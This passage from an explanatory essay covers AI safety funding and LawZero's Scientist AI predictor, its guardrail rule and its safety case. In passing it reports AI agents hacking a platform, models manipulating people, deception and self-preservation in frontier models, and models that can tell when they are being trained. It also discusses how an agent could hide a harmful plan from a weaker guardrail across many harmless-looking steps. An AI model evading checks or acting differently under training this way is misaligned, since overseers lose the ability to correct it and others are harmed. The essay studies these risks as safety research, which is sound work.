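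Recent incidents have made the premise more plausible. Benton cites hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet. AI systems can evidently do serious harm without a human-like desire to rule. But these cases do not establish that a future system could permanently escape correction, the outcome that would justify the largest budgets.

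### Whether the field could use the money

Even a government that accepts that the risk is real might doubt that researchers could spend a third of its AI budget well. New researchers need years of training. A funder in a hurry may support weak projects, or reward people for describing their existing work as safety research.

By Silva and Oduro's count, safety's share of papers at leading conferences rose more than tenfold in five years. Reaching a third of papers would still take another fivefold increase, and a funder can't judge from a count of papers whether the newest projects are as useful as the earlier ones.

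Salaries suggest that the shortage is more of experienced people than of ways to spend money. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, the $84 million proposed for the American centre would employ 210 people and leave nothing for computers. The $10 million its predecessor had in 2024 would have employed 25. Public institutes could spend much more than this just by matching what companies pay.

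In the short run, however, paying more would mostly move existing experts out of companies rather than create new ones. That is worthwhile if the public needs independent researchers more than the companies need safety staff. Bengio thinks it does, and in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026) he urged frontier lab employees to join the effort outside. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. Amodei's theory implies that these employees should stay, since a company that loses its most careful staff has less to offer in a race to the top.

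Some people are already leaving AI companies to work on evaluation. Benton was about to join METR when he wrote about leaving Anthropic, although Karpf predicts that evaluators will move to AI companies. Many more employees might be willing to leave. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, but signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than giving up a job, so this is only a loose guide to how many would leave. Better-funded public institutes would at least give them another place to work.

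Funders can usefully spend money on computers sooner than on training programmes, and the computers would help researchers whose experiments are too small to support many conclusions about frontier models. For grants, a funder can raise its budget in stages and check whether reviewers are still rejecting excellent proposals for lack of money. If they are, the field can use more. The number of applications is less informative because a large new fund attracts good and bad proposals alike.

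Several of these disputes depend on facts that governments could help establish. Companies' main advantage would shrink if outsiders could study frontier models early and in depth. Companies would have a stronger case for leading if evaluators could publish damaging findings, with the evidence, without losing access to the models. Better safety tests would let funders pay for results and care less about the exact share spent on safety. The size of the risk is the hardest to settle. People who share LeCun's view of the risk will find a third excessive even if the money is well spent, while those who share Bengio's may accept considerable waste.

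## LawZero, from private donations to government money

Bengio started a laboratory with private money while governments were still deciding how much to spend on AI safety. He began the work in spring 2024 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*) and launched it as LawZero on 3 June 2025. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) said it was responding to evidence of deception, self-preservation and unintended goals in frontier models. The laboratory had over 15 researchers and came out of Mila, which remained its operating partner.

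LawZero had raised about US$30 million by its launch, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The donors included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. LawZero became a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Nonprofit status removes shareholders who want a return, but it offers less protection against a government that provides most of the funding. In June 2025, however, LawZero named only private donors.

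### A predictor without goals

LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Bengio and 12 co-authors set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would propose theories to explain the world, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

Suppose a factory's output has fallen, and the manager asks whether replacing a certain machine would fix the problem. The system generates two possible explanations, a faulty machine (60% likely) and a bad batch of material (40%). Replacing the machine has a 90% chance of working if the machine is at fault and a 10% chance if the material is. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. A system that used only the most likely explanation would output 90%, which is far too high.

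LawZero's researchers argue that agency consists of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two, according to a summary on LawZero's research page.

Today's language models learn to imitate human writing, including writing by people who flatter, deceive, or try to stay alive. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a different method, which starts by sorting the training data into facts and claims. If a company's website states that its medicine is safe, the data would record only that the company said so on a certain date. The system would then assign a probability to the medicine being safe. Only direct measurements, the results of running code, and proven mathematics would enter the data as facts.

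LawZero would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. If a system forecasts a bank's failure, depositors may read the forecast and withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. Developers who rewarded forecasts for coming true would be teaching the system to cause bank failures. LawZero would instead train on a fixed set of past data and ignore what happened after the system answered. The system could still predict that its forecast would start a run on the bank, but training would not have rewarded it for starting one.

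### How a guardrail would decide

LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. It would check an AI agent's proposed action and block it if harm is too likely. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that compares the odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't. The odds are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

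In a hypothetical example, an agent that manages a hospital's computers needs more storage and proposes to delete old backups. The designers have marked the permanent loss of patient records as a harm and set the guardrail to block any action that at least triples the odds of that loss.

| Proposed action | Chance of loss if blocked | Chance of loss if allowed | Odds multiplied by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
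| Delete the backups now | 0.1% | 3% | 31 | Block |
| Copy them elsewhere, then delete | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.5 | Allow |

The same rule can apply to answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer.

Choosing a threshold means judging how much risk is acceptable, and a purely relative threshold can give odd results. Raising the chance of a disaster from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds by only 2.7, so the hospital's guardrail would allow it. Designers would probably want an absolute limit as well. Small risks can also accumulate. The guardrail would allow each of ten actions that multiply the odds by 1.5, but together they multiply the odds by about 58. Bengio and colleagues address this by setting a separate limit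 for the whole series of decisions, but they leave the method for enforcing it to future work.

The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. That is reasonable when the action is deleting files, but not when it is installing a security update that would stop an attack in progress. The authors say such cases need separate analysis.

### Could the predictor acquire goals anyway?

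Even a system trained only to predict might acquire goals by accident. In July 2026, LawZero released a paper by Bengio and colleagues that presents a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe under stated assumptions. They argue that a predictor would have to understate danger repeatedly, in a coordinated way, to get a complex harmful plan past its own guardrail. Random errors rarely form such a pattern, and LawZero's training would not reward the predictor for producing one.

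The proof groups all possible predictors by how far their answers are from those of an ideal reasoner with the same data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

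This arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows either number, and the authors acknowledge that they cannot compute them directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. Measuring R directly is especially hard for accurate predictors, because a network with random settings almost never performs as well as a trained one.

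An example in the paper shows how much the risk depends on whether the guardrail's errors are related. To cause severe harm to 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. But if a single flaw caused every error, such as a general tendency to underrate psychological harm, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. The paper describes its figure as illustrative, and its proof does not assume independence, but the proof does need some other reason to believe that R is small.

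The wider case for Scientist AI rests on several assumptions:

- Developers can sort training data into facts and claims reliably. The paper lists requirements for this but does not provide a finished method.
- With enough data and computing power, the predictor's answers approach those of the ideal reasoner.
- The ideal reasoner would itself be safe behind the guardrail. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even perfect reasoning could miss it.
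- Nobody has rigged the data or the system's starting assumptions to steer its conclusions.

Another objection is that a capable system may have learned things that its answers don't reveal. LawZero replies that the system must write out its explanations in ordinary language and assign a probability to each step. A false explanation would tend to make the system's predictions worse, and training would penalise that. LawZero admits that this is only a partial solution, since some of what a network has learned may never appear in words.

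LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes, or more capable agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

### Could it keep up with the agents it checks?

A guardrail that understands less than the agent it checks may miss a dangerous plan. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues mathematically that a weaker system cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful one. Bengio and his co-authors had already accepted in 2025 that a guardrail must match the intelligence of the system it oversees. The critics then ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if a trustworthy system were equally capable and cost about as much to run.

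One reason to build a guardrail is that agents already exist and companies want to use them. A guardrail that stops most harmful actions is worth having even if it can't stop them all. Some actions are also easier to judge than to invent. For example, a system can recognize that deleting a hospital's only backups is dangerous without being a brilliant hacker. This argument is weaker for a very capable agent that hides its purpose across many harmless-looking steps, which is the kind that worries Bengio most.

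LawZero's longer-term answer is to build the agent from the predictor itself. Separate code that people could inspect would choose the actions, and the predictor would check them. This would remove the untrusted agent, but the safety case would not cover the new design. LawZero says it is working on this extension.

Experiments so far provide little evidence about whether Scientist AI, LawZero's alternative to today's models, works. The one experiment on LawZero's research page provides useful evidence about a danger in existing language models. It used models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models often identified it with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so a future model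 might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently.

Other researchers have tested guardrails that use predictions, though not LawZero's. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more on predictions did not steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on predictions could protect agents, but the benefit varied with the model and setting. It could also stop agents from finishing tasks, and it cost much more to run. Better predictions might improve the results, but LawZero would still have to show that its guardrail was worth the extra cost.

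### From US$30 million to as much as C$300 million

The Gates Foundation, an early addition to LawZero's donors, gave a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount but said its total funding had passed US$35 million. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. By then, public money had also funded some of the research. The safety case acknowledges support from Canada's science and engineering research council and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, alongside private donors, although some of that support may have gone to co-authors at universities.

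Canada moved towards direct support in February 2026 with a letter of intent, which was not itself a payment. LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The same month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI during the Munich Security Conference, as heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic* reports. The declaration was not a payment either, but it identified LawZero's field of work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

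The Canadian and German governments announced the money on 16 September 2026 at a conference in Montréal. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) describes the full amount as secured. LawZero (2026) more cautiously calls it a commitment of "up to" C$300 million. The governments may therefore pay less, and a commitment does not mean that LawZero has received the money.

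LawZero plans to use the money to hire researchers in several countries, open an office in Berlin and secure computing power, according to Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*. Part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada, in partnership with Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. Fortin's report does not give each government's share, the number of years the funding covers or any conditions on it.

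How far the money would go depends on how many years it has to cover. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he could imagine 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. Over three years, the full C$300 million would provide C$100 million a year, or C$333,000 a year for each of 300 employees. Over ten years, it would provide C$100,000 a year per employee, and LawZero would still have to pay for computers.

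The maximum commitment is worth roughly US$220 million, at about C$1.37 to the US dollar. That is six times what LawZero had previously reported raising and ten times the initial budget of Britain's Alignment Project. It is small by the standards of a frontier lab, enough for about two training runs on the scale of GPT-4's. Investors valued OpenAI at US$852 billion in March 2026, nearly 4,000 times the commitment, although a company's valuation is not its annual budget.

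LawZero does not need to outspend these companies if it can adapt existing models or sell a guardrail for them. But a guardrail has to keep up with the agents it checks, which will come from companies with far more computing power. LawZero's budget is enough to test whether its ideas work on smaller models, but may be too small to keep pace with every new frontier model.

### Independence from the governments that pay

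In 2023 Bengio called for a network of nonprofit labs funded jointly by several democracies. LawZero is a nonprofit, and both of its state funders belong to the G7, one of the groups he suggested starting with. But it is a single organisation with one main idea, Scientist AI. Its second office, planned for Berlin, will not be an independent lab that could pursue a different approach if that idea failed.

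The governments also have their own aims. Solomon said that investing in LawZero would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that AI was built "on Canadian terms". The alliance that Canada and Germany launched in February seeks to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. In 2023 Bengio wanted rules forbidding the labs from seeking economic dominance. A country can seek sovereignty without seeking dominance, and computers in Canada could protect LawZero if a foreign supplier cut off its access. But the governments' aims would conflict with LawZero's if it wanted to share a safety method with every country while a minister wanted to give domestic companies a head start.

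LawZero also still faces commercial pressure. Patriquin reports that it is developing products to sell and may work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that Solomon also promotes. If LawZero found a serious fault in Cohere's models, publishing it could upset both a business partner and a government funder. Ramadori says the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That is the right attitude for a safety lab, but it would be harder to maintain if LawZero relied on sales to pay its staff.

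In January 2026, LawZero appointed a board that offers some protection (LawZero, 2026). Its chair is Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, and the other members are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano. None joined as a representative of the Canadian or German government. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. The mix of countries and professions resembles the oversight Bengio suggested in 2023.

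The board may be less independent of Bengio. Harari co-wrote the *Science* article with him, and Pisano runs the institute Bengio founded. These ties could help the board defend LawZero's mission against a minister, but they could also make members slower to question whether Scientist AI is the best use of the money. The board's first-year priorities included fundraising and computing strategy, so the people who protect LawZero's independence must also keep its funders' support.

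If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have provided about six of every seven dollars in LawZero's reported funding. Having two funders helps most if they contribute similar amounts, because LawZero could then lose one and keep half of the public money. If one government paid 90%, it would have almost as much influence as a sole funder. A contract that fixed several years of payments and let LawZero publish without a minister's approval would protect it better than any choice of board members.
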